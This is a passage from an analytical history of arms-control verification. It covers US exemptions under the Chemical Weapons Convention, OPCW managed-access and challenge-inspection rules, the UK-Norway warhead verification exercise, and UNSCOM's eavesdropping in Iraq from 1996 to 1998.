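- has belonged to or taken part in a group involved in terrorism;
- has committed an act that would be a felony under American law; or
- would pose a risk to the national security or economic well-being of the United States.

No court can review the decision. The third ground is broad enough to cover a suspected industrial spy with a clean record. But it helps only if someone suspects the inspector, and a recruited engineer of the kind O'Malley described would look much like any other engineer.

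Section 6727 goes further with a national security exception. The president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. Under the wording in the U.S. Code, a refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the president needs no outside approval, and the power extends beyond challenge inspections.

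Owners of private sites also received protections. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause. Bailey had warned that this might be nearly impossible to do in time. A country requesting a challenge inspection did not have to supply evidence that met the American standard, and it could wait until 12 hours before the inspectors arrived to name the exact site. A company like Dixie can ask for a written agreement with the OPCW that lists the areas, equipment and records inspectors may not examine.

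O'Malley had suggested that the government should pay if a company lost a trade secret despite official assurances. Congress created a similar remedy in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, which lets the Court of Federal Claims hear claims against the United States when the actions of OPCW staff amount to taking property without compensation. Critics thought the law required too little proof from companies and would invite unfounded claims.

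### An invitation to other states?

The power to refuse inspections and the ban on exporting samples drew the most criticism. The treaty contains no right to refuse, so a president who used the power could put the United States in breach. The Congressional Research Service's November 2003 briefing *Chemical Weapons Convention* reported that critics feared the power would encourage other countries to adopt similar exemptions even if no president ever used it.

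Smithson had made the same argument before the law passed. She predicted that other states would refuse American requests for challenge inspections and prevent inspectors from having samples analysed in outside laboratories. Inspectors would rarely need such analysis, she wrote, but when they did, it might settle whether a country had cheated. She also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules as they stood.

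Supporters of both provisions argued that they protected national security and commercial secrets. A government may also accept a treaty more readily if it keeps a last resort for unforeseen cases. These arguments are reasonable, but a government hiding nerve gas could also make them.

Lehman's idea of protecting secrets without weakening verification much is a useful way to judge the American measures. An FBI escort, the right to reject a suspicious individual and a written list of what is off limits should hardly hinder honest inspectors, while a refusal stops the inspection entirely. The sample ban seems to fall in between, because a laboratory in the United States can still do the analysis, but other members have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion.

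Smithson's prediction about refusals is hard to judge because no member seems to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The American exemptions may be one reason, but there were others. In 2003 the United States accused Iran and Sudan of violations without requesting inspections of either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American delegation said that challenge inspections would be ineffective at finding illicit weapons and could clear a guilty country.

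### The forecast and the record

OPCW inspectors have worked in the United States since 1997. They began by inspecting former weapons plants and chemical defence sites and monitoring the destruction of the American stockpile, which was completed in July 2023. Routine inspections of American chemical companies started in 2000.

No case of an OPCW inspector spying on an American site for a foreign government seems to have become public. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of November 2003, no one had been prosecuted for unlawfully disclosing information obtained under the treaty. This is evidence against the more alarming forecasts of 1997, such as the claim by Bruce Merrifield, a former Commerce Department official, that the treaty would "open the floodgates" to espionage. It is weaker evidence against Bailey's forecast, because a company might never discover that its secrets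 had been carried out in a disguised pen.

Inspectors have broken confidentiality in at least one case. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that investigators had found that two of its former inspectors had breached their duty of secrecy, after an internal assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked. The dispute was about the conclusions of the OPCW's inquiry, not an inspected company's secrets.

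The best-known attempt to spy on the OPCW came from outside the organisation. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, next to the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of their hired car. At the time, the OPCW was dealing with the attack in Douma and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The four men had travelled on diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them. The Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, made the case public that October, and Russia called the men's visit routine.

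O'Malley had named the right city, but the GRU team targeted the inspectorate's network rather than one of its inspectors, and it was probably more interested in those two investigations than in American trade secrets. Depending on how the OPCW separated its systems, a successful intrusion might have exposed information from many countries, and FBI agents accompanying inspectors at American factories could not have prevented it.

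The Senate's resolution called for an independent oversight office at the OPCW to check every year whether the organisation was storing confidential information safely. American agencies could normally share intelligence with the OPCW only after concluding that a leak would do no more than minimal damage.

According to the Dutch government, the four Russians had planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. The laboratory had no samples from inspections in the United States, because the Senate's eighteenth condition bars sending them abroad.

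## Managed access: how a site is opened without giving up its secrets

Managed access limits what inspectors see, measure and take away. Ronald Lehman defended it before the Senate. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex contains the rules for challenge inspections, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists the annex as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widened nuclear inspectors' access, has similar rules.

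The draft treaty that Vice President George Bush took to Geneva in 1984 had no such limits and gave hosts no right to refuse an inspection. According to Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless*, this shocked other governments, which were used to monitoring arms control from a distance. Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990) describes the original idea as a rather dramatic last resort. Vogel's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) credits the managed access rules to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had advised the American negotiators. The industry was probably not the only influence, since the British government was also testing inspections at its own military sites to inform the talks.

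Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, six years before the revelations about UNSCOM, so managed access addresses a fear of inspectors in general. It works the same way against a spy, a curious engineer and a careless one, because it limits what anyone on the team can see. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex does not deal specifically with an inspectorate that helps a member state eavesdrop.

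### Notice, perimeter and exits

A challenge inspection starts when a member state sends the OPCW a request that names the country and describes the suspected violation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Experts at a Washington workshop considered such a vote extremely unlikely, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). The 28 participants, from eight countries, had talked through an imaginary inspection of a chemical complex.

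The accusing country can withhold the location until 12 hours before the inspectors land, and the host can start clearing desks as soon as it learns it. Nobody from either country may serve on the team.

The two sides then settle the perimeter, the line around the area open to inspection. The accuser proposes one. A host that dislikes it may offer an alternative, which must contain the whole requested area and stay close to it. An innocent host might want a wider line to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building while they are still waiting outside, but a guilty host might want one to have more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line is used.

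The host must still give access within the area the accuser asked for, no later than 108 hours after the team lands in the country. Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses all its time has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department treats the 108 hours as an absolute right, though others dispute this. Chemical plants and weapons sites that the host has already declared to the OPCW normally have to open in little more than a day.

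In return for the delay, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site, starting 12 hours after the team lands. Tucker found that the OPCW gave this self-monitoring no credence. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over, filming the exits and keeping their own traffic logs. They may also inspect departing vehicles. If the host restricts a search, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is carrying nothing relevant.

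Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles drove out. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. Incriminating documents could have left in someone's car.

### Inside the site

Before the inspectors go in, the host must brief them on safety and give them a map or scale drawing showing every structure. It may also point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan listing where they want to go, show it to the host and consider any changes the host suggests.

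The host and the inspectors negotiate access to each place. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
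- ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, and enter only those; and
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. In an example from Tucker, the team stands at the door of a pilot plant while one member walks through to check for prohibited weapons. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches, and may not use these protections to hide a violation.

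Part X provides no way to settle a disagreement between inspectors and host over how much access is enough. The inspectors' main recourse is their report, which must assess how far the host cooperated and whether they could do their job.

Inspectors and hosts also negotiate over photography. The workshop expected the host's own staff to operate the camera and each side to keep a print. The OPCW had excluded digital cameras because their images were too easy to alter.

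### Samples, the observer and departure

Inspectors may take air, soil, waste water and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, but inside it they have to negotiate with the host. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during an inspection, which may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

To stop samples from revealing as much as they did in the American propellant trials, the OPCW uses "blinding" software that hides part of the results. At the strictest of its five levels, the chemist learns only whether any chemical on Schedule 1, one of the treaty's three lists, is present. The software doesn't name the chemical or show how closely it matches the reference, and the chemist can't even tell whether the machine is working properly. The software also doesn't report chemicals outside the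 treaty's lists, so a team that suspected a new poison would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory. Because of the Senate's ban, samples taken in the United States can't go to a laboratory abroad. The workshop preferred to carry out every analysis in front of the host, without blinding.

The accusing state may send an observer, who is a greater counterintelligence problem than the inspectors because he or she represents that state, can speak to its embassy throughout and is less obliged to protect sensitive information. The host may refuse the observer, but the inspection report will record the refusal. In one British mock inspection, the organisers gave the man playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of concealment.

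After the inspection, the team and the observer must leave the country promptly. The inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. They must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The host can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW decides, but should agree wherever possible.

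### Choosing rooms at random

Entry to randomly chosen rooms is the one technique on the list whose effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a building has 200 rooms and five of them hold evidence of a violation. The inspectors may enter 40 rooms, which they choose at random. They miss the evidence only if all five of those rooms are among the 160 they don't enter. The chance of that is

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32

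so they find at least one of the five about 68 per cent of the time. If they enter 80 rooms, the chance of missing all five falls to about 0.08, and they succeed about 92 per cent of the time. The host keeps 120 rooms closed and a violator still runs a high risk. The second 40 rooms add much less than the first 40, however.

The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that nobody can move the evidence. Inspectors at the perimeter can watch what leaves the site, but not what staff carry between rooms. A host that used the days before entry to gather all the evidence into one room would cut the inspectors' chances to 20 per cent with 40 rooms and 40 per cent with 80. The calculation also assumes that the host can't predict or influence the choice of rooms, and that inspectors will recognise the evidence when they see it, which may be difficult if computers are logged off and equipment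 is covered.

In the workshop's imaginary inspection, the host offered five randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in a research laboratory. If only one room had held evidence, the inspectors would have had one chance in three of entering it. Some participants thought the inspectors should not have accepted the offer. According to Tucker, random choice works best when the spaces look identical and have the same purpose, like a row of storage bunkers. Because every room in the laboratory was different, several participants wanted the inspectors to walk past all the open doors first and then pick five. The inspectors could then have used their judgement, but the host would have had to give them a glimpse of every room.

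### Practice inspections in Britain and the United States

The Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave took an early paper on the British trials to Geneva in June 1989, as Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, shows. By November 1990 the government had completed six practice challenge inspections at its own sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). They tested whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites. The negotiators received the United Kingdom's 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

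John Walker of the Foreign Office summarised the lessons of the British trials for Tucker's workshop. His main finding was that a host could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it had prepared the site carefully. He advised hosts to be open where they had no particular security concern, because this made them more credible where they did. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that they were being steered.

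Walker's finding is encouraging, and it comes from an official whose job included protecting secret sites. It is better evidence on whether a host can admit inspectors safely than on whether those inspectors would detect cheating.

American practice was more guarded. Tucker reported that some of the worst briefings in any exercise were at US military sites, where the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible. The US government's readiness programme had helped sites prepare since 1990, so inexperience probably does not fully explain the poor briefings. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency held a trial at a commercial chemical plant in 1992. It cost about $5,000, according to Vogel, whereas staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected real inspections to cost $50,000 to $70,000 each.

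Smithson describes similar behaviour at real, routine inspections after 1997. During one of the first, the inspectors had brought the wrong plug adapter and couldn't run some of their equipment. Their American escorts refused to lend them the right one or let them buy it nearby, because it would not have been on the list of approved equipment, which was meant to keep out hidden devices. Smithson was a severe critic of American conduct under the treaty, but she added that both sides later admitted mistakes and that the escorts became more cooperative.

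At least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections by 2002, all with teams of about ten, while the workshop's scenario called for 30 inspectors. Language was a problem even for a small team. At a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

### Dismantling a warhead in Norway

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect than chemical plants because the object inspectors want to check is itself secret. Giving inspectors unrestricted access to a warhead would reveal military secrets and could breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported on three years of joint work on this problem.

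The main exercise took place in June 2009 at a mock weapons complex in Norway. Britain and Norway swapped roles to avoid leaking real weapons knowledge. The Norwegians played hosts from Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland was dismantling its last ten Odin bombs and had invited Luvania to follow one of them. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors had to track it for several days as it moved from one sealed container to another.

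The hosts collected phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and covered sensitive objects. They handed out numbered notepads at the entrance to the high-security area, then took them back at the exit and read the notes. Inside that area, Torland's staff made all the measurements with their own equipment while the inspectors watched.

In return, the inspectors could have rooms checked for hidden radioactive material and sealed. They set glitter in adhesive on each seal and photographed the random pattern it made. They later compared photographs in an office where they could use their own software, to make sure nobody had swapped a seal.

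The inspectors were highly confident that the same objects had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets. But the exercise exposed weaknesses on both sides. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles proved almost impossible to seal. The inspectors couldn't seal covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantling, and a cover might have hidden a container for smuggling material out.

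Norway and the United Kingdom also warned that answers that are harmless individually can become sensitive when combined. They suggested that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it had seen all of them.

The teams came from two friendly governments that had planned the exercise together, and the inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary. The result is good evidence that the procedures can work when both sides want them to, but much weaker evidence that they would work with a host that is trying to cheat.

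### Information barriers

To check the containers without learning what a real warhead's radiation would reveal, the inspectors used an information barrier, a device that measures something secret but shows only a yes-or-no result. Its detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a container, and software compared them with those of the material the host had declared. A green light meant the declared material was there, and a red light meant there was too little of it or none. The device then deleted the data. The teams used it four times, and it confirmed the declared cobalt each time.

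The central difficulty is that the host must trust the device to leak nothing, while the inspectors must trust it to report accurately. If the inspectors supply the device, the host may fear a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host supplies it, the inspectors may fear that the light will turn green whatever is in the container. The inspectors cannot check the result against the raw measurement, because the device exists to hide it. The OPCW's strictest blinding leaves its chemists in much the same position.

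Norway and the United Kingdom tried to solve this by designing the device together. They built two prototypes, one in each country, from simple commercial parts that were easy to inspect. Before the device was used, inspectors could ask the host to replace any part and take the original away to examine, so a host that had tampered with a part risked having it chosen. After a measurement, inspectors could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data, which is also the part a cheating host would have most reason to tamper with.

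The exercise did not fully test this solution, because the teams only simulated the checks that would prove the equipment genuine and safe to bring in. The two governments also wanted later versions to measure the plutonium's grade and mass, and they noted that each addition made the device more complex. More complex devices are harder for either side to check.

Even a perfect device could show only that a container held the right kind of material, not that the material came from an Odin bomb. Torland could have presented a fake at the start, and the inspectors would have tracked it to the store as if it were real. The two governments called this the initialisation problem and left it unsolved. Documents about the bomb's history helped only a little, because Torland had supplied them.

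### The 1993 estimate and the replies to it

American intelligence agencies made the main objection to managed access in August 1993. In an estimate that Porter Goss quoted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, they described their ability to monitor the Convention as "severely limited" and likely to remain so for the rest of the decade. They warned that a nation "determined to preserve a small, secret program" could thwart challenge inspections at undeclared sites by using the delays and managed access rules that the treaty allowed.

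The procedure in Part X makes this plausible. A host has up to five days, can use cars that nobody may search, and may cover equipment. Participants in Tucker's workshop agreed that a violator would almost certainly not let inspectors into a building that contained filled chemical munitions. Refusing would do it less harm than getting caught.

The treaty's supporters mostly accepted that a small programme might escape detection, but questioned how much that mattered. John Holum, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the treaty made secret work more likely to be detected and more expensive. A 1991 study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Vogel quotes, recommended judging the inspections together with national intelligence, defences against gas and diplomatic pressure. Vogel also thought that a country would struggle to use chemical weapons on a militarily significant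 scale if it had to hide its stocks. That argument is less reassuring about terrorism, which requires only a small quantity. Goss pointed to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and Vogel conceded that the treaty would not rule out another.

Delay also helps a cheat hide some kinds of evidence more than others. A cheat can remove papers and a few shells in an afternoon, but chemical traces can last for weeks, as one of the American trials showed. Blinding would not necessarily hide such traces if the chemical was on the treaty's lists, so a cheat would do better with a new agent that was not listed.

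The workshop's participants thought that inspectors could realistically hope for no more than a "whiff of cordite", such as a pattern of discrepancies that the host could not explain. A host that stalls or covers too much will also look suspicious. But an honest host with a secret aircraft in the hangar may do the same, and inspectors cannot always tell the difference.

The estimate seems right about small programmes, but it is not a strong argument for dropping managed access. Most governments, including the American one, would have refused unlimited inspections of their most secret sites, so the alternative to managed access was probably no challenge inspections.

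### A procedure that nobody has used

In 1999 Smithson called challenge inspections untested. Tucker found that no member had requested one by mid-2002, and none seems to have taken place since. Before requesting one, governments had to weigh the risk to their intelligence sources and the chance that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Tucker's participants thought the first request was long overdue, but warned that a poor first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility.

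The United States passed up an obvious opportunity for an inspection in April 2018, when it led missile strikes on sites it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington had not sent inspectors if it knew enough about the sites to hit them with missiles.

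## The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved in Iraq, 1996 to 1998

Iraq had none of the protections of managed access in 1991, because it had just lost a war. After an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the embargo on its oil would stay until the Council was satisfied. The Council created UNSCOM to deal with the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and to help the IAEA deal with the nuclear programme.

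### Sweeping powers and no intelligence service

The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus ran UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997. He reported directly to the Security Council instead of to the UN Secretary-General, an arrangement unique in UN history according to *Iraq Disarmed* (Ekéus, 2023). His inspectors could visit any site without notice, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could copy documents, take photographs and samples, question staff, install monitoring equipment and fly over the country. Tucker (1996), who had been an UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

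UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they needed intelligence to know where to look. UNSCOM never had an intelligence section of its own, as TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) pointed out, so it asked governments for help. More than 30 supplied intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly, Ekéus wrote in his chapter of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq* (2002).

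The United States gave UNSCOM the most intelligence help. From the late summer of 1991, it flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for UNSCOM at its own expense. UNSCOM chose what to photograph and told Iraq a day in advance where the plane would enter and leave, so the flights were not secret. But the film went to Washington first, and UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters. Washington controlled its satellite pictures more tightly, letting UNSCOM's leaders look at them but not keep them.

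Much of what is publicly known about these arrangements comes from Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had inspected Soviet missile sites under the INF Treaty. He joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to set up the unit that received and analysed information from governments. He gave his long interview in *Yale-UN Oral History* (Ritter and Sutterlin, 1998) two months after resigning in protest at American policy. He was unusually well placed to know what UNSCOM did, but he had quarrelled with many of the people he describes and thought highly of his own part in events.

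Ritter described an office in Bahrain called Gateway, which the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran to brief inspection teams on their way into Iraq and debrief them on their way out. The name came from the centres where American INF inspectors had assembled. At first the Americans showed satellite pictures only to American inspectors, but they relented after UNSCOM's staff threatened to do without the office. Gateway stood across a lagoon from the Iraqi embassy, and Ritter thought the Iraqis knew exactly what it was for.

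Governments also lent most of the inspectors, typically for a few weeks. More than 7,000 people served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). They signed an agreement not to report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ekéus gave permission to those who asked openly, because he knew that a missile expert on a government's payroll could hardly refuse to talk to his employer. Ritter considered even this naive, because he believed that every inspector lent by a government briefed it privately afterwards. He also claimed that some Russian inspectors reported to their embassy in Baghdad, which passed the information to the Iraqis. If so, Iraq also benefited from inspectors reporting to their own governments.

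Ritter became one of them when he returned in July 1995. He had been a UN employee until early 1994, but staffing rules kept the UN from rehiring him, so the US Defense Department paid him instead.

### From hidden weapons to Saddam's bodyguards

Iraq's declarations were false from the start, and it usually admitted to a programme only after inspectors had found evidence of it. In Tucker's example, Iraq said that ten scientists had worked on its biological weapons programme, but UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

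UNSCOM's best early information about how Iraq hid things came from Israel. For several years Ekéus had thought direct contact was too politically dangerous. Israel instead gave its intelligence to Washington, hoping it would reach UNSCOM, but American rules on sharing another country's secrets prevented most of it from being passed on. Direct exchanges began in 1994. That October, Ritter flew to Israel with a Russian and a German colleague to ask for more than documents. He knew that Israeli forces could pick out and destroy one vehicle in a moving convoy in Lebanon, and he wanted UNSCOM to learn how to find a particular lorry in Iraq. The Israelis refused some of his requests but agreed to help plan operations. From 1995, with American approval, UNSCOM took U-2 film to Israel, where Israeli specialists studied it for signs of hidden equipment.

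In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the concealment. Iraq responded by leading Ekéus to a chicken farm and handing over some 1.5 million pages of documents. Ritter thought that Kamel's technical information was limited and that Israel had already supplied the outline of the concealment system. But the defection forced Iraq to admit that it had been hiding material, and it gave UNSCOM evidence to show the Security Council.

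The two organisations Kamel named also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, according to officials quoted in the Washington Post article *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). Anyone listening for shipments of missile parts would therefore also hear about Saddam's protection. Missile telemetry had posed the same difficulty under SALT II, but here the unrelated information could help someone kill or overthrow the country's ruler. Ekéus said that he explained this to members of the Security Council in early 1997, about a year after the listening began.

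### Scanners and tape recorders, 1996 and 1997

Ritter proposed the eavesdropping during a 1995 trip to Israel, and Ekéus approved it in 1996. It was fairly simple signals intelligence. Inspectors used digital tape recorders and commercial scanners, which search the radio spectrum for transmissions. TIME reported that they carried the equipment in backpacks. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), a Boston Globe article, described inspectors at UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters listening in on radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies, and dated the start of the eavesdropping to February 1996.

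The inspectors worked out which frequencies the Iraqi security units used, then recorded the transmissions. They picked up the Special Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that officially escorted them. Couriers took the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation.

Accounts differ on who supplied the scanners. Lippman and Gellman wrote that Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for them, and TIME named the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Lynch wrote that the United States provided them. The account of Israeli supply is more detailed and appears in two separate reports, so it is probably right about the first sets, but both countries may have supplied equipment at different times.

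Some of the messages were what UNSCOM had hoped for, such as warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were coming and orders to hide things, but by the time anyone had decoded them the inspection was over. The British also had to go through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, and TIME reported that 99 per cent of it was useless.

Ritter refused to discuss interception in his interview, but he explained how his teams provoked the Iraqis and watched what they did. He would land in Baghdad and tell his hosts only how many people and vehicles to expect the next morning. Most of his team learned the destination from sealed envelopes on the way. At the site, inspectors noted number plates and recorded when vehicles passed and when an Iraqi official picked up a radio. UNSCOM then compared these notes with intelligence from every other source to work out who had been talking to whom.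 He sometimes chose a place where he expected to find nothing, to see how the Iraqis reacted.

An inspection could succeed without finding anything, because the alarm it caused showed UNSCOM which units to watch. Iraq told the Security Council that such visits were provocations. UNSCOM could not answer properly without revealing its methods to Council members whom Ritter, at least, suspected of helping Iraq.

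American officials said that UNSCOM had stayed within its mandate because the purpose was to find banned weapons and anything else was a bonus. Ritter said that UNSCOM's legal adviser, John Scott, reviewed what Ekéus authorised and found a basis for it in the Council's resolutions. These gave UNSCOM very wide powers, although Tucker's list of agreed powers does not include interception. Ekéus maintained that UNSCOM, not the United States, ran the operation, which seems accurate for collection in 1996 and 1997. But UNSCOM could not decode the tapes itself, so three governments learned what was on them before it did.

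### The American takeover in March 1998

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekéus in July 1997. By the end of that year he and his colleagues were worried about what would happen if the Iraqis searched an inspector and found a scanner.

As an alternative, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, worked with the CIA to build small automatic receivers and hide them in ordinary objects. In March 1998 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency sent personnel to Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team, and they secretly installed the devices. The receivers monitored only the frequencies the NSA had chosen. They transmitted the signals they picked up to a relay in a nearby country, which sent them by satellite to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to TIME, computers there searched the conversations for key words.

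Butler and his deputy knew of this system. In a separate operation, American intelligence hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network, apparently without UNSCOM's permission.

American officials gave the inspectors' safety as the reason for the change. TIME added that the British were tired of the tapes. Ritter told Lynch that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it would have sole control, and that the Americans "bullied their way in and took it over". All three explanations could be true. An unmanned receiver protects inspectors, but concern for their safety does not explain why fewer people could read the results afterward.

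Lippman and Gellman reported that under the new arrangement, Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the intercepted material. Weiner wrote in the New York Times that a handful of Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the system, though he may have been counting intelligence staff outside UNSCOM as well. In both accounts, the people with access did not include the Russians, French and Chinese who also worked for UNSCOM.

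It also left out Ritter, who had started the eavesdropping. American officials cited his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, defended him against the allegation about Israel, saying that UNSCOM's chairman had approved the way intelligence was handled. When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused the United States of cutting off UNSCOM's intelligence, but American officials replied that they had cut off only him.

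Even Butler and Duelfer received less than UNSCOM had before. Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had returned complete transcripts, whereas the NSA sent edited extracts. Some UNSCOM officials believed that the NSA was also deliberately working slowly to hide how good the system was. Washington said that it withheld only material irrelevant to UNSCOM's work. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to Fort Meade to look at the raw material.

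The public record does not show whether Washington held back anything that UNSCOM needed. The visit to Fort Meade is some evidence that it did not, but a single visit could not show what the NSA had collected in other months. It seems clear that UNSCOM had lost the means to check. Butler denied handing over any UNSCOM function to the Americans or using the information to help them. His denial is hard to reconcile with what American officials told the Post, unless he meant only that the operation still had his approval.

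### What UNSCOM and Washington gained

UNSCOM learned much from the eavesdropping about how Iraq hid things, including which organisations took part and how they reacted to an inspection. Ekéus said the system helped UNSCOM counter the concealment. The eavesdropping did not lead inspectors to weapons, however. Iraq complained to the Security Council that Ritter's teams had visited 475 sites without finding any, and Ritter did not really dispute this. He answered that Iraqi guards had turned his teams away at gunpoint or kept them waiting for six to eight hours while the Iraqis emptied the building. He said his inspections had still proved that the Iraqis were lying.

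American officials played down what their government gained from the eavesdropping. They told Lippman and Gellman that the intelligence Washington kept was of "scant value" in its campaign against Saddam. A senior intelligence official told TIME that it "helped us only moderately", but the same article reported that the devices had recorded information about Saddam's guards and possible bombing targets. These officials were answering the charge that the United States had misused UNSCOM, so they had reason to make the gains sound small, and they also decided what counted as a gain.

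Ritter gave a higher estimate, saying that UNSCOM knew "a hell of a lot" about presidential security, though he insisted that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. He also acknowledged that what he learned about the Special Republican Guard reached the Israeli, American and British experts who helped him analyse it, and that it would obviously be valuable to them.

William Arkin, a defence analyst, found evidence of a different benefit. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Arkin obtained the target list, spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts, and reported in the Washington Post that 49 of the 100 targets were part of the regime, including the barracks of individual guard battalions. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM compiled to inspect particular buildings had become the basis for the target folders used by pilots and missile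 crews. Lynch wrote that it was unclear whether the intercepts had also helped to choose targets. If Arkin was right, UNSCOM's ordinary inspection files may have been more useful to the Pentagon than the intercepts. Officials could then truthfully call the intercepts unimportant even though Washington had gained a lot from the inspections.

Ekéus later warned that governments that help inspectors eavesdrop will be tempted to use the system for "extracurricular" purposes. He wrote in his Carnegie Endowment chapter that some clumsy attempts to do so had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and given the culprit nothing of value. He did not name the country.

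### Was Iraq hiding weapons or protecting Saddam?

Most people following the inspections at the time took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons. Ritter was sure it did, as was the Washington Institute, which named four Iraqi security organisations as hiding them. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no such arsenal, though over the following years troops recovered several thousand chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. This left the question of why Saddam had endured years of sanctions instead of letting inspectors see that he had disarmed.

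The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the organisations that kept Saddam Hussein alive and in power. The usual explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he might still have banned weapons. Koblentz draws on captured Iraqi documents, recordings of Saddam's meetings and interviews with former inspectors. In his view, governments took Saddam's fear for his safety as proof of a hidden arsenal, and this mistake helped lead to the 2003 war.

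The timing supports him. Tucker describes Iraqi officials threatening inspectors in the first two years after the Gulf War, when Iraq really was concealing major programmes. Mylroie (1998), in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*, a newsletter strongly hostile to Saddam, noted that under President Clinton, blocked inspections became an issue only after Kamel's defection. That was when UNSCOM began to go after the security units.

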